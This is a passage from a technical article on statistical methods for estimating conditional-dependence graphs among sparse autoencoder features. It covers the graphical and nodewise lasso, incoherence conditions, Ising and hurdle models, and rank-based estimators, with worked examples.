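The fitted covariance of every pair of features is within $\lambda$ of the sample covariance, and for joined pairs the difference is exactly $\lambda$. These conditions imply that two features lie in the same connected component exactly when a chain of pairs with sample covariances above $\lambda$ in absolute value links them. Anyone who reads the components as clusters would therefore get the same clusters from a plain correlation graph with a cutoff of $\lambda$, provided the features are standardised. Only the pattern of edges inside a component carries information about conditional dependence.

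*A Constrained L1 Minimization Approach to Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation* (2011) introduces another estimator, CLIME. The estimate is the matrix $\Theta$ with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which every entry of $\hat\Sigma\Theta - I$ is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. CLIME keeps the penalty on absolute values but does not use the Gaussian likelihood.

### A false edge that more data does not remove

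Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent features with variance 1. Let $Y$ and $X_3$ each equal $0.6(X_1+X_2)$ plus independent noise that brings their variance to 1. Two later-layer features that draw on the same two earlier features might behave this way. $Y$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.72, but they are independent given $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the true graph has no edge between them.

Suppose the analyst knows all these correlations exactly and predicts $Y$ from the other three by minimising

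$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(Y - b_1X_1 - b_2X_2 - b_3X_3\big)^2 + \lambda\big(|b_1|+|b_2|+|b_3|\big)$$

The squared error is halved here, as is common, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $2\lambda$ in the earlier nodewise formula. At the optimum, the covariance between the prediction error and a predictor must equal $\lambda$ if the predictor's coefficient is positive and $-\lambda$ if it is negative. If the coefficient is zero, the covariance can be anywhere from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$.

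Now try the correct answer, $b_3 = 0$. The other coefficients are then $b_1 = b_2 = 0.6-\lambda$, and the prediction error is $\lambda X_1 + \lambda X_2$ plus noise. Its covariance with $X_3$ is $0.6\lambda + 0.6\lambda = 1.2\lambda$. The maximum allowed is $\lambda$, so the correct answer is not optimal and $X_3$ must enter. With all three predictors active, the conditions are

$$b_1 + 0.6\,b_3 = 0.6-\lambda,\qquad b_2 + 0.6\,b_3 = 0.6-\lambda,\qquad 0.6\,b_1+0.6\,b_2+b_3 = 0.72-\lambda$$

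and the solution is $b_3 = 0.2\lambda/0.28 = 0.714\lambda$ and $b_1=b_2 = 0.6-1.43\lambda$. Shrinkage causes the error. It leaves part of the effects of $X_1$ and $X_2$ unexplained, and $X_3$ is correlated with both leftovers, so one coefficient on $X_3$ costs less than restoring two.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Coefficient of $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 or more | 0 | 0 |
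| 0.42 to 0.72 | 0 | $0.72-\lambda$ |
| between 0 and 0.42 | $0.6-1.43\lambda$ | $0.714\lambda$ |
| exactly 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

No positive penalty makes the lasso select $X_1$ and $X_2$ without $X_3$. Over a wide range of penalties, it selects only $X_3$, the one feature it should exclude. The AND rule doesn't help, because $Y$ and $X_3$ are interchangeable here and the regression of $X_3$ wrongly selects $Y$ in the same way. The rule would help if $Y$ were $0.4(X_1+X_2)$ plus noise. $X_3$ would still enter the regression of $Y$, but $Y$ would stay out of the regression of $X_3$, because its coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ sum to $0.8$, which is below 1.

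The signs of the coefficients also matter. If $Y$ depended on $X_1 - X_2$ instead, the leftovers would contribute $0.6\lambda - 0.6\lambda = 0$, and the lasso would exclude $X_3$.

### What the recovery theorems assume

The figure 1.2 is one case of a quantity that decides whether nodewise regression works. For a feature $a$ and a feature $b$ that is not its neighbour, Meinshausen and Bühlmann define

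$$S_a(b) = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{neighbours of }a} \operatorname{sign}(\theta^a_k)\;\theta^{\,b}_k$$

where $\theta^a_k$ is the true coefficient of neighbour $k$ in predicting $a$, and $\theta^b_k$ is its coefficient when the same neighbours predict $b$. Their *neighbourhood stability* assumption requires $|S_a(b)|$ to stay below a fixed number less than 1 for every such pair. If it exceeds 1 anywhere, the probability of avoiding false neighbours for that feature goes to zero as data accumulate, under the penalties their theorem uses. The incoherence condition is a stricter version that ignores the signs and adds up absolute values. Zhao and Yu gave a closely related condition for ordinary lasso regression in 2006, under the name irrepresentability.

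The theorem also assumes independent samples from a Gaussian distribution and several further conditions:

- The other features must leave a minimum share of each feature's variance unexplained. Exact duplicates violate this, and near-duplicates come close.
- The number of features may exceed the number of samples $n$, but only as a fixed power of $n$, and each feature's number of neighbours must grow more slowly than $n$.
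- When the other neighbours of $b$ predict an adjacent feature $a$, their absolute coefficients must have a bounded sum. This holds if adjacent features share only a few neighbours.
- Every true edge must have a partial correlation that is large compared with the sampling noise, whose size is about $1/\sqrt n$.

Under these assumptions, the probability of recovering the exact graph approaches 1 exponentially fast. A result by Wainwright, which Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008), in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, use as their point of comparison, gives a more exact sample size. Nodewise regression succeeds when $n$ is at least a constant multiple of

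$$\left(d + \frac{1}{\theta_{\min}^2}\right)\log p$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $d$ the largest number of neighbours, and $\theta_{\min}$ the size of the weakest edge. Going from 1,000 features to a million only doubles $\log p$. Halving the strength of the weakest edge quadruples its term. Large dictionaries are therefore less of an obstacle than weak edges, as long as incoherence holds.

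Incoherence holds in graphs without cycles and when the precision matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning that in each row the absolute off-diagonal entries add up to less than the diagonal one. The 1,000-variable simulation was close to this second case. Each variable had at most four neighbours with entries of 0.245, for a total of at most 0.98 against a diagonal of 1, although a final rescaling changed these values. The method added only two false edges in this simulation, where the condition was likely to hold, but it missed 638 true edges because the dependencies were weak and there were only 600 samples.

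### Two graphs on which the graphical lasso is stricter

Ravikumar and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the graphical lasso. Their incoherence condition concerns pairs of features:

$$\big\|\Gamma_{S^cS}\,(\Gamma_{SS})^{-1}\big\|_\infty \le 1-\alpha, \qquad \Gamma = \Sigma\otimes\Sigma$$

The set $S$ contains the true edges and the diagonal, $S^c$ contains the missing edges, $\alpha$ is a positive margin, and the norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. The matrix $\Gamma$ has one row for each pair of features, and for Gaussian data its entries describe how the products $X_iX_j$ vary together. The penalty shifts the fitted covariance of every joined pair by $\lambda$, which changes the covariance that the graph implies for an unjoined pair. The condition keeps that change below $\lambda$. If the change exceeds $\lambda$, the fit has to add a false edge.

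Their first example, which comes from Meinshausen's *A note on the Lasso for Gaussian graphical model selection* (2008), is a diamond. It has the same structure as the failure worked above, with a general correlation $\rho$ in place of 0.6. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated but joined, because they have common effects, and the only missing edge is between $Y$ and $X_3$. The covariance that the graph implies for $Y$ and $X_3$ depends on four side covariances, each with weight $\rho$, on the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with weight $2\rho^2$, and on the variances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with weight $\rho^2$ each. The condition is therefore

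$$4\rho + 4\rho^2 < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho < \frac{\sqrt2-1}{2}\approx 0.207$$

The paper prints this limit as 0.2017, apparently by transposing digits. It also quotes Meinshausen's result that the graphical lasso fails above $\sqrt{1.5}-1$, or about 0.225. For a small penalty, the weights above give the same figure if we use the actual signs and drop the two variances, which the penalty does not apply to. The requirement is then $4\rho+2\rho^2\le 1$. Nodewise regression needs only $2\rho<1$.

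The second example is a star. The hub correlates at $\rho$ with every spoke, so any two spokes correlate at $\rho^2$. The graphical lasso's condition is $2\rho+\rho^2<1$, which requires $\rho$ to be below $\sqrt2-1$, or 0.414, as the paper says. When the unpenalised variance is left out, the same calculation shows that small penalties actually begin to fail at $\rho = 0.5$. Nodewise regression meets its condition for any $\rho$ below 1 because a star has no cycles.

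| | Nodewise lasso | Graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence concerns | covariances of features | covariances of products of features |
| Sufficient sample size, up to a constant | $(d+\theta_{\min}^{-2})\log p$ | $(d^2+\theta_{\min}^{-2})\log p$ |
| Diamond | $\rho<0.5$ | $\rho<0.207$ |
| Star | any $\rho<1$ | $\rho<0.414$ |

Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that the $d^2$ in the sample-size bound comes from their proof rather than from the estimator. They also leave open whether the graphical lasso's incoherence condition is stricter on every graph. The bound's constant depends heavily on the margin $\alpha$ through the factor $(1+8/\alpha)^2$, which is 289 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 6,561 for $\alpha=0.1$. Because the bound is an upper limit on the sample size needed, it is better for comparing situations than for planning a sample.

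### Hubs

The star graph is relevant to SAE features because their co-activation graphs contain hub-and-spoke patterns. If each spoke has correlation $\rho=0.8$ with the hub and the penalty is 0.1, the graphical lasso on the correct star would fit hub correlations of 0.7, which imply a correlation of $0.7^2=0.49$ between spokes. The correlation in the data is $0.8^2=0.64$. The gap of 0.15 exceeds the penalty, so the estimate must include edges between spokes, and by symmetry it joins every pair. With 20 spokes, this adds 190 false edges to the 20 true ones and makes a single hub look like a tightly connected community.

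Nodewise regression avoids this error but has a different one. When a spoke is the target, the hub's coefficient is 0.8 regardless of the number of spokes. When the hub is the target, the spokes share the work of predicting it, and with 20 of them each coefficient falls to 0.06. The partial correlation between the hub and one of $m$ spokes is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho^2}}$$

or 0.22 for 20 spokes and 0.10 for 100. In a small sample, the regression of the hub is likely to drop some spokes by chance. The AND rule then deletes those edges, while the OR rule keeps them because the spoke regressions still find the hub. An apparent lack of hubs in an AND graph may therefore come from the rule.

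The graph's overall density also matters. *Sparsistency and rates of convergence in large covariance matrix estimation* (2007) finds that a penalty on absolute values can guarantee both an accurate precision matrix and the right zeros only if the number of edges grows no faster than the number of variables. For learned features, this means the average number of neighbours per feature must stay bounded as the dictionary grows.

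### What thresholding and reweighting repair

In the worked example where the lasso fails, the false coefficient is proportional to the penalty, while the true ones stay near 0.6. At $\lambda=0.05$, the false coefficient is 0.036 and the true ones are 0.529. Deleting every coefficient below 0.1 leaves the right neighbours, and refitting the regression on those neighbours without a penalty removes the shrinkage.

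The adaptive lasso gets the same result by changing the penalty. Freijeiro-González and colleagues describe it as giving each coefficient its own penalty $\lambda w_j$, where the weight $w_j$ reflects the coefficient's apparent relevance. A usual choice for $w_j$ is one over the absolute value of a first estimate of the coefficient. With the estimates above, the weights are 1.89 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 28 for $X_3$. The second fit leaves out $X_3$ because, without it in the model, its covariance with the prediction error is $1.2\times1.89\lambda = 2.27\lambda$, far below the $28\lambda$ its penalty allows.

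Both repairs need a first estimate in which the true coefficients are clearly larger than the false ones. Suppose $X_3$ is $0.7(X_1+X_2)$ plus a little noise, while $Y$ is unchanged. Only 2 percent of the variance of $X_3$ is now its own, and the lasso gives

$$b_3 = \frac{2(0.7)-1}{1-2(0.7)^2}\,\lambda = 20\lambda, \qquad b_1=b_2=0.6-15\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 0.02$, the false coefficient is 0.4 and the true ones are 0.3. Any cutoff that removes the false edge also removes the true ones, and the adaptive weights penalise $X_3$ least. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the false coefficient is 0.02 and the true ones are 0.585, so both the cutoff and the adaptive weights work. But a penalty that small is usable only when the sampling noise is even smaller, which requires a lot of data.

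Non-convex penalties follow the same reasoning by growing more slowly as a coefficient gets larger. Shrivastava and Chajewska describe one such method for estimating precision matrices, in which Sun and colleagues solve a sequence of reweighted convex problems. It outperformed earlier estimators in Sun and colleagues' experiments. These methods reduce the bias, but they cannot recover information that is missing from the data because features are nearly linearly dependent.

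### Near-duplicate features

When several predictors are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep some of them almost at random and drop the rest, a result that Freijeiro-González and colleagues credit to Zou and Hastie. In the extreme case, where two columns are identical, any split of a coefficient between them gives the same predictions and the same total penalty, as long as both parts have the same sign. The nodewise lasso then has many solutions, and the software returns one of them. The graphical lasso has a unique solution for any positive penalty, so it treats identical columns alike.

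For near-duplicates the sampling noise decides. Suppose B and B′ correlate at 0.98 and each correlates at 0.6 with A. Both have a true coefficient of 0.30 in predicting A, so both edges are real. While both are active, the difference between their estimated coefficients is

$$\hat b_B - \hat b_{B'} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AB'}}{1-0.98} = 50\,(r_{AB}-r_{AB'})$$

where $r$ is a sample correlation. With 100 independent Gaussian samples, the two correlations typically differ by about 0.016, which becomes a difference of 0.8 in the coefficients. With the halved squared error and a penalty of 0.1, the coefficients add up to only about 0.5. Whenever the difference would exceed that sum, the lasso sets the smaller coefficient to zero. This happens in about half of all samples of 100 and a fifth of samples of 400, and each edge is equally likely to be the one that disappears.

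If A depends only on B, the lasso can also choose the wrong copy, B′. B′ then correlates with A at 0.588, and in about 23 percent of samples of size 100 it has a higher sample correlation with A than B does, so it enters first. With samples of size 400, this happens about 7 percent of the time. In both situations, the estimate is good evidence that A is linked to B or B′, but poor evidence about which. Dictionaries often contain such copies when an SAE spreads one concept over several directions.

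### How often the conditions fail in practice

Heinävaara, Leppä-aho and colleagues (2016), in *On the inconsistency of ℓ1-penalised sparse precision matrix estimation*, tested whether real data satisfy the graphical lasso's condition. They drew random sets of genes from measurements of 20,252 genes in 1,215 breast-cancer samples. For each set, they inverted the correlation matrix, set entries below 0.1 to zero, and treated the result as the true graph. The condition held reliably only for very small sets and essentially never for 20 genes or more. They then ran the graphical lasso on data simulated from these graphs, tuning the penalty to return the true number of edges. Even so, the share of returned edges that were correct fell as the sets grew and approached the level of random guessing for the largest.

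These graphs were not very sparse, which partly explains the failure. On average, 60 percent of the entries in the precision matrices were zero, so a gene in a set of 20 had about seven neighbours. The theorems predict good results when each gene has few neighbours.

Their synthetic test is harder to dismiss, because its graphs have a clear sparse structure. A few inputs $x$ determine many outputs through $y = Ax+\varepsilon$, and the outputs are independent of one another given the inputs. The non-zero entries of the precision matrix grow with $1/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, so cutting the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 makes most of them 100 times larger. The penalty on the true graph rises in proportion, while its likelihood improves only logarithmically, so a wrong graph with small entries gets a better score.

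With two inputs, ten outputs and a noise level of 0.1 or less, the graphical lasso and CLIME performed close to random guessing, even with 1,000 samples. SCIO, which estimates the precision matrix one column at a time, did somewhat better. When given the exact covariance matrix, the graphical lasso recovered every graph that satisfied the incoherence condition, but its precision fell quickly once the condition failed. The theorem establishes only that the condition is sufficient, but on these graphs it also appeared necessary.

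Heinävaara and colleagues conclude that all methods with this type of penalty fail on such models, although they did not test the nodewise lasso. The stability condition suggests that the nodewise lasso would also fail on many of them. With two inputs and little noise, a standardised output is close to $\cos\varphi\,x_1+\sin\varphi\,x_2$, and the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to more than 1 unless one is zero. Two outputs that weight the inputs with the same signs therefore usually violate the condition, as $Y$ and $X_3$ did.

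Near-linear dependence of this kind occurs in neural networks. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*, applied a lasso to the scores that image classifiers give to 1,000 categories. In the cases they report within a single network, the scores of three or four other categories predicted a category's score with a relative error between 0.9 and 4.3 percent. Replacing the score with the prediction left overall accuracy almost unchanged. When they used one network's scores to predict another's, some of the selected categories made little sense, such as broccoli and corn for hamster. Feng and colleagues interpret these selections as signs that networks organise images differently from people. A simpler possibility is that a nearly singular covariance matrix allows many small sets of categories to predict equally well, and the lasso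 returned one of them. SAE features differ from category scores, but they are also computed in large numbers from a shared vector.

Analysts can often avoid the need for incoherence by inverting the sample covariance matrix and keeping the largest entries. In the tests with two inputs and ten outputs, this worked much better than any of the penalised methods when the noise was low. Both approaches were given the true number of edges. Inversion needs more samples than variables, which was impossible for the gene data but is easy for a few hundred SAE features recorded on a million tokens. For such data, the lasso's main advantage is its convenient sparse output, and thresholded partial correlations are a sensible check on it.

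The condition is hard to check because it depends on the unknown graph. An analyst can compute it for the estimated graph, and a value well above 1 is a warning. A value below 1 is less reassuring, because an estimated graph with false edges may satisfy the condition when the true graph does not.

### Non-Gaussian and dependent data

Ravikumar and colleagues' theorem also covers non-Gaussian data, provided the sample covariances converge quickly to the true covariances. The sample size above applies to *sub-Gaussian* variables, whose extreme values are no more common than those of some Gaussian. These include all bounded variables. If only the first $4m$ moments are bounded, the factor $\log p$ becomes $p^{\tau/m}$ with $\tau>2$. For 16,384 features and $m=2$, the factor rises from about 10 to more than 16,000. For non-Gaussian data, the theorem guarantees that the estimator recovers the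 zeros of the precision matrix, which need not correspond to conditional independences.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann added a small amount of heavy-tailed noise to their simulated Gaussian data. The share of false edges rose from 0.8 to 1.4 percent under the OR rule and from 4.8 to 5.2 percent under the AND rule. This is encouraging for slightly contaminated measurements, but SAE codes are mostly zeros and much further from Gaussian.

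Newer theory also covers dependence between samples. Mesforush and Parhi (2026), in *Lasso Universality Under Linearly Dependent Covariates in the Sparse Regime*, study tables of the form $X = AZB$, where $Z$ has independent sub-Gaussian entries, $A$ mixes the rows and $B$ mixes the columns. They prove that, when few true coefficients are non-zero, the lasso's squared error approaches the value it would have if $Z$ were Gaussian. This result about coefficient accuracy uses a weakened form of incoherence that limits correlations only along the direction in which the penalty biases the estimate. They note that recovering the exact set of non-zero coefficients and their signs needs the stronger, uniform condition. Non-Gaussian data can therefore leave prediction error unaffected while the recovered edges are as prone to error as before. An SAE also applies thresholds after its linear step, so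 its codes do not generally have the form $AZB$.

Even where the sub-Gaussian theorem applies, its guarantee requires far more data when features are rare. Consider an on/off feature scaled to variance 1. If it fires on half of all tokens, its sub-Gaussian parameter $\sigma^2$ is 1. If it fires on 0.5 percent, its value when active is about 14 standard deviations above its mean, and $\sigma^2$ is about 19. The sample size required by Ravikumar and colleagues' bound grows with $(1+4\sigma^2)^2$, so with everything else equal, the rare feature needs about 230 times as many independent tokens.

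## Estimating dependence among features that are almost always zero

Because SAE codes are mostly zero, never negative and usually skewed when active, even a perfectly recovered precision matrix can give the wrong conditional-dependence graph. One can keep the linear estimate and interpret it only in terms of linear prediction, or fit a model designed for data with many zeros. Each such model adds assumptions, and none makes up for the lack of data on features that rarely fire.

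### What a linear edge still means

*Non-asymptotic Estimation of Sparse Partial Correlation via Joint Partial Regression* (2025) starts from the fact that the precision matrix describes linear prediction for any variables with finite variances and an invertible covariance matrix. Even for codes that are far from Gaussian, a non-zero $\Theta_{jk}$ therefore means that feature $k$ improves the best linear prediction of feature $j$ after all the other features have been used. The squared partial correlation is the share of the remaining variance that feature $k$ removes. For such codes, neither quantity determines in general whether the two features are conditionally independent.

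The earlier example with a weak and a strong B shows that two features can have a nonzero partial correlation even when they are conditionally independent. Let B be off on 98 percent of tokens, have strength 1 on 1 percent and strength 2 on 1 percent. Given B's strength, A and C fire independently, each with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.9 when that strength is 0, 1 or 2. The correct graph therefore has no edge between A and C. Their covariance is 0.0081, of which a linear adjustment for B removes $0.0187^2/0.0491 = 0.0071$. The remaining covariance gives a partial correlation of 0.35, because the firing probability rises ninefold when B's strength doubles, and a linear adjustment cannot fit that increase.

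The linear graph can also make the opposite error and omit an edge between dependent features, even when there are only two. Suppose each feature fires on 1 percent of tokens, and they fire together on 0.1 percent, ten times as often as chance. Each has strength 1 when it fires alone and 0.294 when they fire together. The lower strength offsets the more frequent co-firing, so their covariance is zero and the graph has no edge between them.

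*A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods* (2014) credits Baba and colleagues with the condition that rules out the first error. If the average values of A and C are linear functions of the other features, conditional independence implies a zero partial correlation. The paper also warns against replacing the covariance matrix with a robust one that gives extreme values less weight. With skewed noise, many robust versions produce non-zero partial correlations even when the relations are linear and A and C are conditionally independent. For rare features, the replacement can fail completely, because one popular robust estimator uses the most tightly concentrated half of the sample, and a feature that fires on 0.5 percent of tokens can be zero throughout that half.

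### When on/off data follow the graph

Recording only whether each feature is on or off makes linearity easier to satisfy. If B has only two values, any function of B is linear, since a straight line can pass through any two points. In a chain A–B–C of such features, the partial correlation of A and C given B is therefore exactly zero.

Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, show that for on/off variables, the inverse covariance matrix has a zero for every pair that a single other variable separates in the graph. This covers every missing edge in trees and in graphs made of triangles that meet at single nodes. For these graphs, they prove without a Gaussian assumption that the graphical lasso followed by a threshold recovers sufficiently strong edges, given incoherence and on the order of $d^2\log p$ samples.

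When the graph contains a cycle, the zeros in the inverse covariance matrix generally no longer match the graph's missing edges. In a ring of four features, numbered in order, separating feature 1 from feature 3 requires conditioning on both 2 and 4. The average of feature 1 given those two can depend on whether they fire together, and capturing this requires a product term $X_2X_4$ that linear regression leaves out. The inverse covariance matrix of Loh and Wainwright's example ring has no zeros.

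The size of the error varies a lot. In their ring, where each variable is on about 98 percent of the time, the false partial correlation is only 0.003, against 0.10 for the true edges. In a ring where each feature fires on about 0.46 percent of tokens and each edge multiplies the odds of firing by 100, the false partial correlations are 0.10, against 0.30 for the true edges. Many correlations that analysts would draw as edges are smaller than 0.10.

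Adding the right products corrects the matrix, but choosing them requires knowing the graph. Loh and Wainwright instead regress each variable on all products of up to $d$ others, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. With 256 features and $d=3$, each regression has about 2.8 million predictors. Another part of their result applies to strengths and takes less computation. If a variable with several levels gets one on/off column per level, the tree result holds again. In the earlier example, splitting B into a "weak" column and a "strong" column removes the false edge of 0.35.

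### The Ising model and its regressions

The Ising model, in which a missing edge is a coupling $J_{ij}$ of zero, handles cycles without product terms. Its field $h_i$ sets how readily feature $i$ fires on its own. With supports $s_i\in\{0,1\}$ and no fixed number of active features, the log-odds that feature $i$ fires, given the others, are

$$\log\frac{P(s_i=1\mid\text{rest})}{P(s_i=0\mid\text{rest})} = h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j$$

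so a coupling of 2.3 means that one feature multiplies the odds of the other by ten.

The Ising model has the highest entropy of all distributions with given firing rates and pairwise correlations. *Minimax entropy* (Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the model that adds no structure beyond those measurements. It therefore includes only pairwise dependencies, so a fitted Ising graph misses an exclusive-or among three features, as a co-activation graph does.

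Neuroscientists have tested this assumption on data that are also mostly zeros. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) reviews two decades of such models and finds that they often predict higher-order patterns well. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) fits a logistic model to each neuron in a recording of 1,485 cells from a mouse hippocampus. The models were fitted only to pairwise statistics, but they also predicted all but 0.15 percent of the three-way correlations within experimental error. This is encouraging for SAE features, though an analyst should run the same check on the codes by counting how often triples of features fire together.

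Fitting the joint model directly is impractical because its normalising constant $Z$ sums over every on/off pattern, or about $10^{77}$ of them for 256 features. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, avoid $Z$ by fitting the log-odds equation for one feature at a time:

$$\min_{h_i,\,J_i}\ -\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\log P\big(s_i^{(t)}\mid s_{\text{rest}}^{(t)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|$$

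This is the nodewise lasso with logistic regression in place of linear regression. Statisticians call the product of these conditional probabilities a *pseudo-likelihood*, because it stands in for the true likelihood.

Their theorem assumes independent samples, bounded dependence among each feature's neighbours, and an incoherence condition with margin $\alpha$. As before, $p$ is the number of features. With $n$ at least of order $d^3\log p$ and

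$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{16(2-\alpha)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

the method finds no false edges, with high probability, and keeps every edge whose coupling exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt d\,\lambda$.

The theorem's model codes the states as $-1$ and $+1$ and has no fields, so every variable is on half the time. Adding a field to the regression is easy, but the theorem's penalty suits balanced variables. With 16,384 features, a million tokens and the most favourable margin ($\alpha=1$), that penalty is 0.05. The regression can return a non-zero coupling only if some covariance exceeds the penalty. In the $\pm1$ coding, two features that fire on 0.1 percent of tokens have a covariance of at most 0.004, even if they are identical. The regression would therefore miss every edge between such features until the sample reached about 156 million tokens. The constants are conservative, and practitioners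 use smaller penalties, but the theorem's guarantee against false edges does not cover those penalties.

### Ising estimators with weaker conditions

Logistic regression can recover the graph without incoherence if the analyst thresholds the estimated couplings. In *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018) cap the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, estimate every coupling to within a known error, and delete those smaller than half the weakest true coupling. False couplings can be non-zero in the estimate as long as they are small. Wu and colleagues also built graphs that violate incoherence and recovered them once the sample was large enough.

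The price appears in the sample size. In the $\pm1$ coding, let $A_{ij}$ be the couplings, $\theta_i$ the fields and $\eta$ the weakest coupling. The bound depends on the model's *width*:

$$w=\max_i\Big(\sum_j|A_{ij}|+|\theta_i|\Big),\qquad n = O\!\left(\frac{w^2e^{12w}\log p}{\eta^4}\right)$$

The width includes the field, and rare features have large fields. A feature with no neighbours that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens has $|\theta_i|=\tfrac12\log 999 = 3.45$, so the factor $e^{12w}$ is $999^6$, or about $10^{18}$. The factor is 1 for a balanced feature with no neighbours. *A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* (2023) describes the same pattern across efficient methods, with a sample size exponential in the width and logarithmic in the number of variables. These are upper bounds, so recovery may need fewer samples than they suggest. But when the bounds are this large, a guarantee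 that covers any Ising model offers little practical reassurance about sparse codes.

Another method limits the number of edges instead of the total size of their coefficients. *Sparsity-Constraint Optimization via Splicing Iteration* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fixed number of non-zero coefficients and repeatedly exchanges the least useful ones for better candidates, keeping an exchange only if the fit improves. The method avoids shrinkage and, in the paper's experiments, needed fewer samples than lasso-based methods to recover Ising graphs exactly. Its main guarantee requires the loss to curve almost equally in all sparse directions, with the largest curvature at most 1.49 times the smallest. In linear regression on standardised features, a single pair with a correlation above 0.2 violates this requirement. Zhu and colleagues also prove recovery without it, but the method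 must then start with more non-zero coefficients than there are true ones.

### What recording only the support costs

An Ising graph describes the supports, and discarding strengths can create edges that no estimator will remove. The Gaussian chain with correlations of 0.6 gave a false partial correlation of 0.08 when cut at the median. Stronger links make it worse. Let A and B correlate at 0.8, B and C at 0.8, and A and C at 0.64, so that A and C have zero partial correlation. For Gaussian variables cut at zero, a correlation $\rho$ becomes

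$$r=\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho$$

which turns 0.8 into 0.590 and 0.64 into 0.442. The partial correlation between the ends is then

$$\frac{0.442-0.590^2}{1-0.590^2}=0.14$$

With 10,000 independent samples, this false edge is about 14 standard errors from zero.

The Ising model also includes the false edge between A and C. Its exact couplings for the cut chain are 2.31 for each true edge and 0.79 for the false one, so A's firing multiplies the odds of C's firing by 2.2 even when B's on/off state is known. Logistic regression therefore correctly detects a dependence in the cut data, but the cut introduced that dependence.

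Cutting at a higher point, to imitate sparse codes, reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If each variable counts as on only in its top 1 percent, the false partial correlation is about 0.08 and the true ones are about 0.32, so the false edge is a quarter as strong as the true edges, compared with a third when the cut is at zero. SAE codes don't come from a Gaussian chain, so these numbers show the mechanism, not the expected error. The same effect could produce false edges in the Ising graphs that Bhalla and colleagues fitted to SAE codes cut at zero, and in those from *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026), which cuts each attention head's signal at its median.

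### Modelling whether and how much together

Biologists who study single cells face a similar table. Many genes show no detectable activity in most cells and a wide range of activity in the rest. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, proposed a *hurdle model*, which treats whether a variable is non-zero and how large it is as two linked quantities. Let $y_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and let $v_i$ be 1 if it is non-zero and 0 otherwise. The log density is

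$$\log p(y) = v^\top G\,v + v^\top H\,y - \tfrac12\,y^\top K\,y - \text{constant}$$

where exact zeros have positive probability. A pair of features has four parameters. $G_{ij}$ links the firing of one to the firing of the other, $H_{ij}$ and $H_{ji}$ link the firing of each to the strength of the other, and $K_{ij}$ links the two strengths. The edge is missing only if all four are zero, so a sparse estimator should penalise them as a group.

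This model can represent both cases where the linear graph failed. When two features fire together often but weakly, $G_{ij}$ is positive and the strength terms lower their values on tokens where both fire. When A and C depend on B's strength, their log-odds can vary with both whether B fires and how strongly, so the model needs no edge between A and C, provided each sometimes fires without B.

The model assumes that a feature's strength is Gaussian when the feature is active. JumpReLU codes violate this assumption because their non-zero values start at a threshold. Transforming the non-zero values, for instance by taking the logarithm of the amount above the threshold, can improve the fit, and it leaves the conditional independences unchanged because it recodes each feature one-to-one. In simulations, McDavid and colleagues' method detected more edges than existing methods even when the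 data departed from the model. Small sample size is harder to fix, because the term with $K_{ij}$ is non-zero only on tokens where both features fire, and rare features have very few such tokens in common.

Yu, Drton and Shojaie (2020) use hurdle models to estimate directed graphs in *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data*. They show that zeros can help, because the exact directed graph becomes identifiable under a weak assumption, whereas Gaussian data usually leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. But arrows have no obvious meaning within one SAE. The method is better suited to features in successive layers, where the direction is already known.

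### Ranks and ties

Rank-based methods are a common response to skewed data. They assume a *nonparanormal* distribution, which Liaw, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Local Neighborhoods of Non-Gaussian Graphical Models*, define by the existence of functions $f_j$ for which $f_1(X_1),\dots,f_M(X_M)$ are jointly Gaussian. If the $f_j$ are strictly increasing, the graph of the transformed variables is also the graph of the originals. The analyst doesn't even need to know the functions. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of sample pairs that two variables order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, depends only on ranks. *Property testing in graphical models* (2024) relies on a classical result linking it to the correlation of the hidden Gaussians,

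$$\rho=\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\tau\right)$$

The graphical lasso can then use these correlations in place of the usual ones.

A feature that fires on only 0.5 percent of tokens violates the assumption, because a strictly increasing function maps all its zeros to a single value, and no Gaussian variable takes one value 99.5 percent of the time. The zeros also make the estimated correlation far too low. If the feature is compared with an exact copy of itself, two random tokens are tied at zero with probability $0.995^2$, so only about 1 percent of token pairs are ordered and $\tau$ is about 0.01. The sine formula turns this into a correlation of 0.016, even though the two features are identical. Dividing by the number of untied pairs gives the copies a $\tau$ of 1, but the sine formula then no longer holds for other pairs of features.

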